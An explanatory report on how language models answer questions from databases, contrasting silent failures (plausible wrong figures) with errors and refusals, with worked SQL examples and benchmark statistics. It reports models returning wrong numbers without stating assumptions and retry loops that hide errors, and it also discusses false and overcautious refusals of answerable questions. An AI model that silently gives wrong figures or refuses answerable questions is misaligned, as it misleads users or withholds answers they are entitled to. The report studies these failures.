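# Silent and explicit failure when language models query databases

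## How a language model answers a question from a database, and the ways it can fail

Text-to-SQL turns a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It lets someone who has never written a query ask about sales, stock or spending and get a number back. *Genie Agents concepts*, the manual for a text-to-SQL product from the data-platform company Databricks, describes a typical arrangement in which people who know the data set up the tables, sample queries and written guidelines, and business staff then ask questions.

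The model gets a description of the database, infers what the tables and columns contain from their names, and writes a new query for every question, as Ganz and Perigaud (2026) explain in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*. (Both work for dbt Labs, which sells a competing method.) When the inference is wrong, the query can still run and return a wrong number that looks like any other, a silent failure that the user may not notice. In an explicit failure, the user can see that there is no answer because the system refuses, asks a question back or shows an error message.

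### One question and a small database

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a sales manager at a company types "What was revenue last month?" The company's database has two tables. A table is a grid in which each row is one record and each column holds one kind of fact about the records. The *orders* table looks like this.

| order_id | customer_id | order_date | amount | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
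| 101 | 1 | 2026-10-30 | 400 | paid |
| 102 | 1 | 2026-11-03 | 500 | paid |
| 103 | 2 | 2026-11-12 | 300 | refunded |
| 104 | 3 | 2026-11-20 | 200 | paid |
| 105 | 2 | 2026-12-02 | 600 | paid |

The other table, *customers*, has a row for each customer. Its account_type column marks customers 1 and 2 as ordinary and customer 3 as a test account that belongs to the company's engineers. Finance's rule for revenue is to add up the paid orders from ordinary customers by calendar month. Of the three November orders, one is a refund and one comes from the test account, so the right answer is $500.

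### From the question to the sentence

*Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) divides answering a question from a database into preparing the model's input, running the model, and extracting the SQL from its output to try it on a database. *SafeQL* (2026) divides it in much the same way but adds a step in which the system revises the query after running it. Products for ordinary users usually then turn the result into a sentence.

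The model's input is a block of text called the prompt. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues, 2026) lists its four usual components: an instruction to write SQL, the user's question, the schema, and outside knowledge. The schema is the list of tables, columns, data types and declared links between tables. For the manager's question, the schema would show that *orders* has a column called amount but not that finance leaves out refunds, so the prompt has to include that rule as outside knowledge.

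Outside knowledge can be wrong. Estévez and colleagues give an example that converts 17 August 2024 to 60173 in the day count astronomers use, but 60173 is the number for 17 August 2023. A query using that number would run normally and search the wrong year.

A large company's schema is often too big to fit into a prompt, so the system has to pick out the tables that look relevant. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, count 70,000 datasets on the platform their tool searches, and quote a colleague who spends "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ. If the selection leaves out *customers*, the model cannot exclude the test account, however well it writes SQL.

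With the right input the model might write this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON c.customer_id = o.customer_id
WHERE o.order_date >= '2026-11-01'
  AND o.order_date < '2026-12-01'
  AND o.status = 'paid'
  AND c.account_type = 'ordinary';
```

SUM is an aggregate, which computes one result from many rows, according to *Aggregate Functions* in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. The conditions from WHERE onwards filter the rows before the database adds anything up. JOIN combines rows from two tables, as PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables* explains, and the condition after ON determines which rows pair up. The query needs the join because *orders* has no column that marks test accounts.

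Software then extracts the SQL from the model's output and sends it to the database. The database checks that the syntax is valid and that every table and column exists, then computes the result, which here is one row with one column containing 500. If no order had passed the filters, the result would have been null, SQL's marker for a missing value. Crunchy Data's *Aggregate Functions*, a copy of the same manual, points out that readers tend to expect zero instead.

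Finally, a model turns the row into a sentence such as "Revenue in November was $500," and this step can also fail. Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, built a complete chain over Chicago's crime records. In one case the query returned 2,158,897 arrests, but the sentence gave 2,158,806. The model that wrote the sentences also received only the first ten rows of any result, so it summarized longer results from those rows alone. For this reason, Rao and colleagues score separately whether the SQL runs, whether the result is right and whether the sentence matches the result.

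### What the manager may get back

The right answer is $500. Without the last two filters, the same query gives $1,000. With the filter on refunds but not the one on test accounts, it gives $700. If the model takes "last month" to mean the last thirty days, the query gives $600, because it excludes the order of 3 November and includes the order of 2 December. These are all silent failures, because the manager would see each wrong figure in the same wording as the right one. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, describe five such errors that a model could make on a longer question, about the region with the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter. These include using a total instead of an average and a calendar quarter instead of a fiscal one.

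Suppose payments sit in a separate accounting system and *orders* has no amount column. No query can calculate revenue, so a refusal is justified, though it is more useful if it names the missing data. If the database does hold the amounts, the same refusal is a false refusal. Rao and colleagues accidentally produced several false refusals when they put a filter in front of the model in one version of their system. The filter let a question through only if it contained an action phrase and a data word from fixed lists. The lists included "what are the" but not "what is the", so the filter rejected "What is the arrest rate for each crime category?", which the database could answer.

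The system may also reply with a clarifying question, such as whether to subtract refunds. Or the model may write a query for a column named revenue, which does not exist, so the manager sees an error message. Whether any of these responses is right depends on the question and the data.

| What the system did | Clear question, data present: it should answer | Ambiguous question: it should ask | Data missing: it should refuse |
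|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a number | Right answer if the query matches the meaning, otherwise silent failure | Right only if the system guessed the reading the user had in mind, otherwise silent failure | Silent failure |
| Asked a clarifying question | Needless delay | Right response | Wasted turn, since no reply can supply the data |
| Refused | False refusal | Overcautious: one question back could have led to an answer | Justified refusal |
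| Showed an error message | Explicit failure; the user gets no answer that the data could give | Explicit failure; the user does not learn that the question has several readings | Explicit failure; the user may not learn that the data are missing |

An error message is never the best response, but it does not give the manager a wrong figure to act on. How much that helps depends on what the manager would have done with a wrong one.

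### Missing data, ambiguous questions and bad translations

A model can return a wrong number because the data is missing, because the question is ambiguous, or because it translated a sound question badly. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) gives formal definitions that help distinguish these causes. For a question q, a database D and a body of supporting knowledge K, let f(q, D, K) be the set of queries that correctly answer q. Two queries count as different if their results would differ in some possible state of the database. The question is unanswerable if the set is empty, and ambiguous if it has two or more members. In these terms, a bad translation is a query outside the set when the set is not empty.

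Because K is part of the definition, the same question can change category depending on what K contains. The manager's question has one valid query if K includes finance's rule, but may have several if it doesn't. *ARCS* (2026) classifies ambiguity by the part of the database it affects, and "revenue" can be ambiguous in every way it lists: the word may fit several columns (an amount with tax and an amount without), several values in one column (a partly refunded order may or may not count as paid) or several calculations (gross sales, or sales minus refunds). Sullutrone and colleagues count a question as unanswerable if data is missing or if it depends on an outside fact or policy that nobody has supplied, so a question that depends on an unwritten revenue rule could arguably be either ambiguous or unanswerable under their definitions.

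Each cause calls for a different response. When a question is ambiguous, the system should ask for clarification, since the user can usually supply what is missing. Sullutrone and colleagues give the example "List recent courses", which doesn't specify what counts as recent. If the database has no staff records, clarification won't help with a request for the engineering department's administrative staff, so the system should explain what data it lacks. When the system has translated a clear, answerable question badly, it needs a better query or a check that catches the bad one. Asking the manager to clarify would waste a turn, and refusing would withhold an answer that the database could give.

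The causes of a failure are harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest. Renggli and colleagues discuss a question about universities with an overall rank of "5 or below". Most leading models they considered keep the universities ranked 1 to 5, while the correct filter in that context keeps rank 5 and larger numbers. The mismatch could come from a prompt that never explained the order of the ranks, a model that lacked common knowledge, or a flaw in the test data, and Renggli and colleagues allow for all three. Builders will look for a better model if they blame the model, or write a definition if they blame the prompt.

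### One query, or an agent that tries again

In the simplest design, the model writes one query and the system runs it. If the database rejects the query, the run ends in an error. Rao and colleagues compared a pipeline of this kind with one that added a retry loop. The loop first tests the query with EXPLAIN, a command that makes the database plan a query without running it. If the test fails, the system sends the error message back to the model, which writes another version. After three failed attempts, the system prompts the user to rephrase the question.

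Some systems go further and use an agent, a model that runs its own queries to learn about the database before it answers. The agent in *AutoLink* (2025) starts without the full schema and looks up table names, columns and sample values as it needs them. Xu and colleagues' agent also checks its intermediate results. If a query returns zero rows, it investigates whether a join or filter was wrong and tries again. It also asks about unclear requests, but if nobody replies, it assumes a default, such as the last seven or thirty days for a question without dates. It lists its assumptions next to the answer so that the reader has a chance to notice them.

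Retrying works on errors that the database can detect. *TAHOE* (2026) separates syntax errors, where the database rejects the query, from semantic errors, where the query runs and returns the wrong data. Detecting a semantic error takes a known right answer or a human check. A retry can turn an explicit failure into a silent one, because an error message carries no information about what the user meant. Suppose the model's first query for the sales manager uses the column revenue and fails because no such column exists. The model replaces revenue with amount, the new query runs without the two filters that finance requires, and the manager gets a wrong figure of $1,000. The risk is greater when the database lacks the data requested. If the manager asks for profit and the database holds no costs, a model told to repair its query may use the closest column that exists.

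Builders of these systems acknowledge the limit. Estévez and colleagues start their correction step only after an execution error, such as a timeout, a nonexistent name or a syntax error. *Chatting with your ERP* (2025) adds a second model as a critic because the model that writes and retries queries cannot judge at that stage whether a result fits the request. Rao and colleagues use "repaired" to mean only that a query passed the test and ran. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, found the same gap outside SQL, in Python programs that fetch figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. With error messages and retries, every program eventually ran, but some still returned the wrong statistic.

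### Who reads the answer

The reader then often has to notice a wrong meaning. OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) advertises a data agent for people who want analysis "without writing queries", and reports that nearly all of the company's product team and over two-thirds of its sales and marketing organization use such agents. One customer, NTT DATA, says non-engineers in sales and corporate functions build their own dashboards with it. Technical training isn't always enough to notice the error either. Estévez and colleagues built their system for astronomers, who work with data all day, but writing SQL takes separate expertise, and a new database takes time to learn.

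Dutta and Moharir observe that the answer often goes to a business user, a compliance reviewer or another specialist who cannot reconstruct the query. Showing the SQL helps only people who can read it, and does not always help them. Xu and colleagues print part of a query more than 180 lines long and remark that it is hard to tell whether it joins the right tables. The manager's query has only seven lines, but someone who did not know that *orders* contains refunds and test purchases would have little reason to notice if the last two lines were missing.

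## Why the database reports no error when the answer is wrong

The sales manager's query runs with or without its last two lines because a database checks only whether it can carry out a query. It checks the syntax, the names, whether the operations suit the data types, and whether the account has permission to read the tables. A query that adds up the wrong column of numbers passes all these checks. The database can't compare the query with what the manager meant, because it receives only the SQL and not the manager's question.

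The schema doesn't contain enough information for the model to choose the right query. Renggli and colleagues describe a table of people whose *active* column holds T for true, F for false or S for suspended. Typically, the schema would declare only that the column holds one character. Asked for inactive people, a model might select the rows with F, which leaves out suspended people, or every row without T, which includes them. It might also guess that the code is N. The database would run that query too, since N is a single character, and would return no rows.

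Even the checks that a database does make have gaps, and these differ between products. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025) found several in SQLite, the database system they used for their tests. If a model puts quotation marks around a column name that doesn't exist, SQLite may treat the name as text and run the query anyway. In another case, a model compared a column with the result of a subquery (a query nested inside another) that returned two values. SQLite used only the first value, so the answer was missing some rows, whereas PostgreSQL would have stopped with an error.

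Type checks miss mistakes as well. One query in the study looked for the fastest driver and ranked 91.610 above 257.320 because the column stored speeds as text, which sorts character by character, and 9 comes after 2. Another query returned 1 instead of 1.416 because SQLite drops the fraction when it divides one whole number by another.

### Counting one order twice

Joins can produce a wrong total even when every name, type and link is right. Suppose a database has two orders, worth 100 and 50.

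| order_id | amount |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |

The first customer paid in two instalments, so the *payments* table has three rows.

| payment_id | order_id | paid |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 60 |
| 12 | 1 | 40 |
| 13 | 2 | 50 |

Someone asks for the total value of the orders that customers have paid for. The answer is 150. Since *orders* has no column for payment, the model joins the two tables:

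```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN payments AS p ON p.order_id = o.order_id;
```

A join returns one row for every matching pair, so the database adds up the amounts in these rows:

| order_id | amount | payment_id |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11 |
| 1 | 100 | 12 |
| 2 | 50 | 13 |

The result is 250. Order 1 appears once for each instalment, so the sum includes its value of 100 twice. The database reports no error because the join is valid, and someone who wanted a list of instalments with the value of each order would need it.

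A correct query tests whether an order has a payment without adding a row for each one:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders AS o
WHERE EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM payments AS p
  WHERE p.order_id = o.order_id
);
```

SUM(DISTINCT o.amount) is not a reliable repair, because it adds each different amount only once. It returns the correct total of 150 here, but if both orders were worth 100, it would return 100 instead of 200.

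The size of the faulty join's error depends on the data. The join gives the right total while every customer pays in full at once, so it could pass a test and then return wrong totals when the company starts to offer instalments. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a third order, worth 100, is still unpaid, and a user asks for the total value of all orders, which is now 250. The join drops the unpaid order but counts the first order twice, so it still returns 250.

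### Other ways to get a wrong number

The mistakes in this table, with invented figures, pass the database's checks too.

| Mistake | Data | Query returns | Right answer | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up daily stock counts | 40 units in the warehouse on Monday, 38 on Tuesday, 35 on Wednesday | 113 units | 35 units, the latest count | A total that is too high, if the reader knows what the warehouse can hold |
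| Skipping missing values in an average | Two customers spent 100 and 50; two bought nothing, and their spending is null | 75 per customer | 37.5 per customer | None |
| Filtering on "clip" when the data contain "Clip" | 500 rows of type "Clip" | 0 | 500 | A zero or an empty result |
| Counting "last quarter" from today | The date is 5 December 2026, but the data end on 15 August. Sales were 310 in April to June and 150 from July onwards | 150 | 310 for the last complete quarter, or a warning that later data are missing | An apparent fall in sales |
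| Choosing the wrong definition of sales | Gross sales of 1,000 and net sales of 900 | 1,000 | 900, if the company reports net sales | None |

Adding up rows works for sales but not for stock, because each stock row records a level, and a unit that stays in the warehouse for weeks may be counted repeatedly. Both columns hold whole numbers, so the database sums either one without an error. Missing values can cause a similar problem. SQL's average skips them, which is what a reader wants when a null means "unknown", as with a product that nobody has rated yet. When nulls mean that customers spent nothing, skipping them doubles the average in the example, and the result doesn't show that it covers only two of the four customers.

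The "clip" filter comes from an experiment in *Same Data, Different Schemas* (Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande, 2026). The model had seen the schema but not the values in the tables, so it had to guess the spelling. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) counted 36 such letter-case errors in the filters of a system built on GPT-4. If the question is about everything except clips, the filter excludes nothing, so the query returns a count that is 500 too high instead of a zero that would reveal the mistake.

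How visible the date error is also depends on where the data ends. If the data had ended in June, the query would have found no sales, and someone might have asked why. Because the data covers half the quarter, the query returns a low total that looks like poor sales.

*SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an ambiguous question in which "sales" could mean gross or net sales. It also describes a database with tables called *dept* and *department*, where a model asked for average salaries could easily pick the wrong one. *TAHOE* shows a query ending in `LIMIT 1`, which returns a single row even though the user wanted to see ties.

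The most common mistakes depend on the database and the questions. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), an AI audit of 288 errors of meaning found 129 wrong filters, 44 wrong joins, 31 wrong aggregates and 30 wrong groupings. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), a test on an Oracle database, grouping or counting at the wrong level caused an estimated 60–70% of the silent failures. In *BiomedSQL* (2025), which uses biomedical questions, 131 of GPT-4o's 251 errors involved a wrong table or join, and 97 involved a missing or wrong threshold, such as a cut-off for statistical significance. Checking only for double counting would therefore miss most of the errors in some databases.

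### How many wrong queries run without an error

Shen and colleagues made one of the largest manual studies of these errors. They tested four text-to-SQL methods on BIRD and Spider, two public sets of questions with reference queries. They ran all four methods with GPT-3.5 and two of them with GPT-4o as well. They then spent about 840 hours examining the 4,602 queries whose results didn't match the reference. The published version of the study sorts the errors into 27 types, while the earlier version that many blog posts cite has 29.

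One figure from the study often appears in a misleading form. Omni's *Why text-to-SQL fails*, a blog post by a vendor of analytics software, attributes 81.2% of failures to schema errors, including misread meanings, and 18.8% to syntax errors. In the study, these percentages cover only execution failures, which the user can see, so they give no information about silent failures. The study's schema errors are usually references to columns that don't exist or that belong to another table. It puts misread meanings in a separate category, and they don't stop a query from running.

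The study's counts suggest that nearly nine in ten errors were silent, meaning the query could still run. Across all combinations of method, model and benchmark, the counts add up to 3,655 errors, of which 73 were syntax errors and 316 were schema errors, or 10.6% together. The estimate is rough because one query can contain several errors, SQLite does not reject a few of the schema errors, and more than a third of the wrong queries were too far off to classify.

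The better model made fewer errors, but a smaller share of them were explicit, so a user who relied on error messages would have missed a larger share. With the MAC-SQL method on BIRD, 96 of 786 errors (12%) were syntax or schema errors when GPT-3.5 wrote the queries, compared with 17 of 448 (4%) with GPT-4o. The number of silent errors also fell, from 690 to 431.

*ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for a count of queries instead of errors. GPT-4o wrote queries for BIRD's 1,534 development questions, and about 677 of them were wrong. A check that detects only execution errors caught 2.95% of the wrong queries, or about 20. *Naive Text-to-SQL Failure Modes*, a web guide from Atlas, probably drew on this result for its claim that about 97% of wrong queries run cleanly and return "a plausible, wrong number". The 97% figure covers one model on one benchmark, and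 it includes every wrong query that ran, even if the result was empty or absurd, so it doesn't show how many returned a plausible number.

The explicit share, the fraction of failures that raise an error, differs between models. In *BIRD-Persona*, Hill, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on BIRD's questions, with three wordings of each question and three descriptions of the schema. They report how often each model's SQL was right and how often it raised an error. Dividing the error rate by the failure rate gives each model's explicit share.

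| Model | Failures, as a share of all queries | Queries that raised an error | Explicit share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9% | 1.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.9% | 1.9% | 7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.6% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0% | 4.2% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 31.2% | 5.4% | 17% |
| GLM-4-32B | 37.9% | 10.5% | 28% |
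| Gemma 4 26B | 37.7% | 16.4% | 44% |

The share of failures that are silent ranges from 56% for Gemma to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no single percentage describes text-to-SQL in general. Models that fail less often tend to have a higher share of silent failures. Gemma's errors were mostly invalid syntax and nonexistent columns, which a database catches.

The wording of the question affected accuracy more than the description of the schema did. Averaged over the nine models, 89% of the SQL was correct when the question named the tables and columns, and 56% was correct when the question used business terms, as business users usually do.

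Builders can remove many explicit failures by giving the model accurate information about the schema, but silent failures remain. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, grounding the model in the live schema cut execution failures from several hundred, by the paper's estimate, to 13. Another 174 queries ran but returned the wrong result. Repair loops can have a similar effect. When the models in *SQLBench* (2024) debugged their own queries over several rounds, fewer queries failed to run, but slightly more ran and returned a wrong result.

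All these shares depend on the benchmarks' reference queries, which are sometimes wrong. Shen and colleagues could not trust the verdict on 1,905 of the 12,340 queries their methods generated, and in about half of those cases the reason was a wrong reference query. When a benchmark marks a correct query as wrong, the query still runs, so it counts as a silent failure. The true share of silent failures is therefore probably somewhat lower than the raw share, though an adjustment of this size would not change the conclusion for the stronger models.

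### The same data in ten schemas

A user normally sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with. To make comparison possible, Kanchinadam and colleagues stored the same data about a social-media platform in ten different schemas. One schema, for example, keeps all accounts in a single table with a column for the account type, while another has a separate table for each type. Four models answered 15 questions on every schema. Because the data were the same, the answer to each question should have been the same across all ten schemas.

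Ten schemas form 45 pairs, which makes 675 comparisons for each model. Gemini's answers agreed in 81.6% of them, Claude's in 67.8%, ChatGPT's in 43.6% and DeepSeek's in 33.9%. Some disagreements arose because a query failed to run, but Claude wrote no invalid queries, so in about a third of its comparisons both queries ran without errors and returned different results.

In a second test, on retail data, Kanchinadam and colleagues used newer models and less ambiguous questions. Agreement rose to 88.7% for Gemini, 82.2% for Claude, 69.3% for ChatGPT and 47.4% for DeepSeek. When they then gave the models a description of the business objects behind the tables and how the schema represented them, disagreement fell to about 10% overall.

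These percentages do not measure accuracy. A model can make the same mistake on two schemas and agree with itself. It can also disagree with itself without being wrong, since several of the social-media questions asked for a top 50, and a tie for fiftieth place would allow two correct lists. Fifteen questions per test is also a small sample. The individual errors are easier to interpret:

- One question asked how many clips users had made from each live stream. In a schema that kept live streams in the same table as other live content, Claude left out the filter for live streams, and the result had about 2,000 extra rows.
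- Another question asked how often people had viewed each creator's content. In one schema, the model joined through the table of streamers, who are only some of the creators, and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843.
- DeepSeek had to find subscribers who follow a creator with more than one channel. It got this right in one schema. In another, where the relevant tables had the same structure, it added up the channels of all the creators that a person followed, so someone who followed two creators with one channel each also made the list.

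The last case shows that a good schema doesn't guarantee a stable answer. In the first two cases, a company with only one of the schemas would have seen a long list of results, with no second list to show that rows were missing or extra.

### Clues that remain in the answer

A raw result sometimes contains a clue that a summary removes. When Kanchinadam and colleagues asked which streamers had hosted the most live streams, one of Gemini's queries put a streamer with no ID at the top of the list, with 2,000 streams. Anyone who saw the table could tell that something was wrong, but a model might summarize it as "The most active streamer hosted 2,000 live streams", which reads like a normal finding. A careful reader could also tell from a column heading such as *gross_sales* which definition the query had used, but the heading is lost when the answer becomes "Sales were $1,000". A null total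 can become "There were no sales last quarter" when the total is null only because the data stopped in June.

Other errors are not visible even in the raw result. If a query counts an order twice and returns a total of 250, the total doesn't reveal the duplication. Unless the system also shows the filters, the dates and the number of rows, the reader can judge only the total.

One remaining sign of a wrong answer is an impossible number. Someone who knows that the warehouse holds 50 units will question a stock of 113. Noticing the sign depends on what the reader already knows, and it works only for large errors. Few people would notice that sales of 1,000 should have been 900.

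Empty results and nulls are another sign of a wrong query, because a wrong filter often removes every row. Shen and colleagues tested a rule that asked the model to rewrite a query if it failed to run, returned nothing or contained a null. Under this rule, the model fixed 75 of 690 wrong queries and broke only four correct ones. But errors from misread meanings fell only from 304 to 275. An empty result can also be correct, for instance when a customer asks for refunds in a month that had none.

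Fixing some of a query's errors can make the rest harder to notice. Gong and colleagues describe a question about how many women opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The correct answer is 26. The model's query returned 0 because it spelled the place name with a small j and looked for "Female" where the database stores "F". With both filters corrected, the query would return 23, which is still wrong because the query also joins the clients to the wrong accounts. Many readers would be suspicious of 0, but 23 is plausible.

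Users can also ask the same question again. If the answers differ and the data haven't changed, at least one is wrong or the question has several readings. Matching answers are weaker evidence, because models tend to repeat their mistakes. A model that takes "sales" to mean gross sales may well do so on every run. In *ZAS-SQL*, Zheng, Gou and Zhang (2026) analysed 1,725 failures by the model DeepSeek-V3 and found that ten recurring patterns covered 81% of them.

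## Weighing a wrong answer against a refusal

The argument that a silent failure is worse than a refusal assumes that the user does not notice the number is wrong, acts on it and passes it on, whereas a refusal makes the user look for the number elsewhere. Suppose the sales manager gets $1,000 for November instead of the correct $500. The manager might order too much stock and put the figure in a report, where colleagues would see no query to check. After a refusal, the manager would probably ask an analyst and lose an afternoon.

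### Whether people notice, and what they do next

The wording of an answer gives users little warning that it is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested language models in general and found that they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a difference too small to help readers much. When a question left out what it referred to, only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap. A model querying a database makes the same kind of mistake when it silently picks one meaning of "revenue".

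People also often accept wrong suggestions. In one condition of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted the AI's suggestions on 122 low-confidence items 77% of the time when they were right and 61% of the time when they were wrong.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested what people do with a wrong answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, using questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and always let participants decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a later experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 and cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. People with no AI answer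 therefore did better than people with a wrong one, which supports the preference for refusals.

Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained or lost ten cents per answer, those with access to the AI consulted it less often and got 17% right, still well below the 33% of those without it. Answering film trivia for ten cents is very different from working on a sales report, and the experiments show how people treat wrong advice but don't measure how often they would get it.

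None of these experiments tracked whether a wrong answer spread beyond its first reader, so the premise that errors spread is an inference. It is plausible, because someone who copies a number into a slide usually leaves out the query. The premise that users can get help elsewhere after a refusal depends on the workplace. A manager can ask an analyst, but a nurse on a night shift may have nobody to ask.

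These studies don't document harm, which would require connecting a wrong figure to a decision and the decision to a loss. Little has been measured even in medicine, where errors can injure people. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or model evaluations. Silent failures are also unlikely to be recorded, because people don't report errors they haven't noticed. A company will mostly have to estimate the cost of a wrong answer from its own decisions.

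### How sure the system should be before it answers

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −X, so that one wrong answer cancels out X right answers. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − X(1 − p) on average. This is better than refusing only when p exceeds X/(1 + X).

| Penalty X | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
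| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 91% |

The rule comes from early work on pattern recognition, where a machine could "reject" a character it couldn't read. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), C. K. Chow derived it in 1957. His *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) examined the trade-off between errors and rejections. In Chow's version, as described in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), an error has one loss and a rejection has another, and the machine rejects when the expected loss from answering is higher than the loss from rejecting. Compared with a right answer, a refusal loses 1 and a wrong answer loses 1 + X, so Chow's machine would refuse when the chance of being wrong exceeds 1/(1 + X), which is the same threshold as before.

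Selective classification, a later approach, doesn't need a penalty for errors. The builder sets the highest acceptable error rate among the answers given, and the system answers as many questions as it can within that limit. Franc and colleagues proved that the best strategy under both approaches is to answer only when the risk is below a cut-off. A company that can't agree on X therefore still chooses a value implicitly. If it releases answers only when they are at least 90% likely to be right, it is acting as if X were 9.

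### How much the reader catches

X depends on the reader as well as on the decision. As an illustration with invented costs, suppose an error that nobody notices costs 10, an error that the reader notices costs 1, and readers notice a share d of the errors. Then

X = 10(1 − d) + d.

If readers notice one error in ten, X is 9.1 and the system should be at least 90% sure before it answers. If they notice eight in ten, X is 2.8 and 74% is enough. The same system could suit analysts who know the data but be too risky for executives who see only a one-sentence answer.

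The share d also varies with the error, since readers catch an impossible stock count more easily than a slightly inflated sales total. A single X for a whole product therefore averages over errors that do very different amounts of harm. The formula also leaves out the time readers spend checking correct answers.

### Two systems and a thousand questions

Suppose a company can choose between two systems and tests both on the same 1,000 questions. The first answers all of them and gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The second gets 690 right and 10 wrong, and refuses the other 300. A simple utility score is the number of right answers minus X times the number of wrong ones.

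| Penalty X | Answers everything | Refuses 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 690 |
| 1 | 800 | 680 |
| 2 | 700 | 670 |
| 3 | 600 | 660 |
| 10 | −100 | 590 |

The cautious system gives up 210 right answers to avoid 90 wrong ones, so it is better only when X exceeds 210/90, or about 2.3. The decision rule gives the same result. If the two systems differ only in the refusals, the other system gets 70% of the 300 refused questions right, and 70% is the threshold when X is 2.3. With the invented costs above, the company should prefer the system that answers everything if its readers catch more than about 85% of the errors.

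At an X of 10, the system that answers everything is right 90% of the time but still scores below zero, so the company would be better off without it. Less accurate systems fall below zero at a lower X. A system that answered everything and failed as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in Hill and colleagues' test (23.5%) would do so once X passed about 3.3.

### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

Most benchmarks would rank the system with 900 right answers first, however harmful wrong answers are. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, which is the same as setting X to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that refusing is never the best choice under such scoring, because a guess with any chance of being right has an expected score above zero and a refusal scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks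 they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

Execution accuracy, the usual score in text-to-SQL, has the same flaw. BIRD and Spider also assume that every question should get a query, as Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024) point out in *TrustSQL*, so a model can never earn credit by refusing.

This affects products because developers use scores to decide what to build and release. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

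*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also reports results for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and refuses if its two answers disagree. For GPT-5, the safeguard raised the score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it, because accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt so the model can decide when to guess. The four leading models in their 2026 test refused more often as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored lower than a system that refuses every question.

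Small models may hardly react to the penalty for a wrong answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised refusals from 20% to 91% when the stated threshold was 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the refusal rate by less than one percentage point. A builder who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into a prompt should therefore test whether changing the number makes any difference, because a high refusal rate doesn't prove that it does.

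### Benchmarks that charge for wrong answers

*TrustSQL* added penalties to text-to-SQL scoring. Lee and colleagues combined questions about flights, university courses and hospital records with questions from Spider, and added an equal number that the databases could not answer. Some referred to columns that don't exist, and others required outside knowledge or a task SQL can't perform. One question asked for the average attendance capacity of all shows, but the database recorded only attendance. A model averaged the attendance column and returned 1326.4.

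A system earns one point for answering a question correctly or refusing an unanswerable one, and nothing for refusing an answerable one. It loses X points for a wrong answer or for any answer to an unanswerable question. Lee and colleagues set X to 0, 10 and the number of test questions. At the highest penalty, one mistake outweighs all the points a system could earn on the other questions. Since half the questions are unanswerable, a system that refuses everything scores 50 out of 100 whatever the penalty. These are some of the results on the flight questions.

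| System | Penalty 0 | Penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 writes the query after GPT-4o has checked the question | 88.9 | −2.5 |
| The same, with GPT-4o also checking the query | 54.5 | 51.4 |
| GPT-3.5 writes five queries and answers only if all agree | 66.2 | 41.0 |

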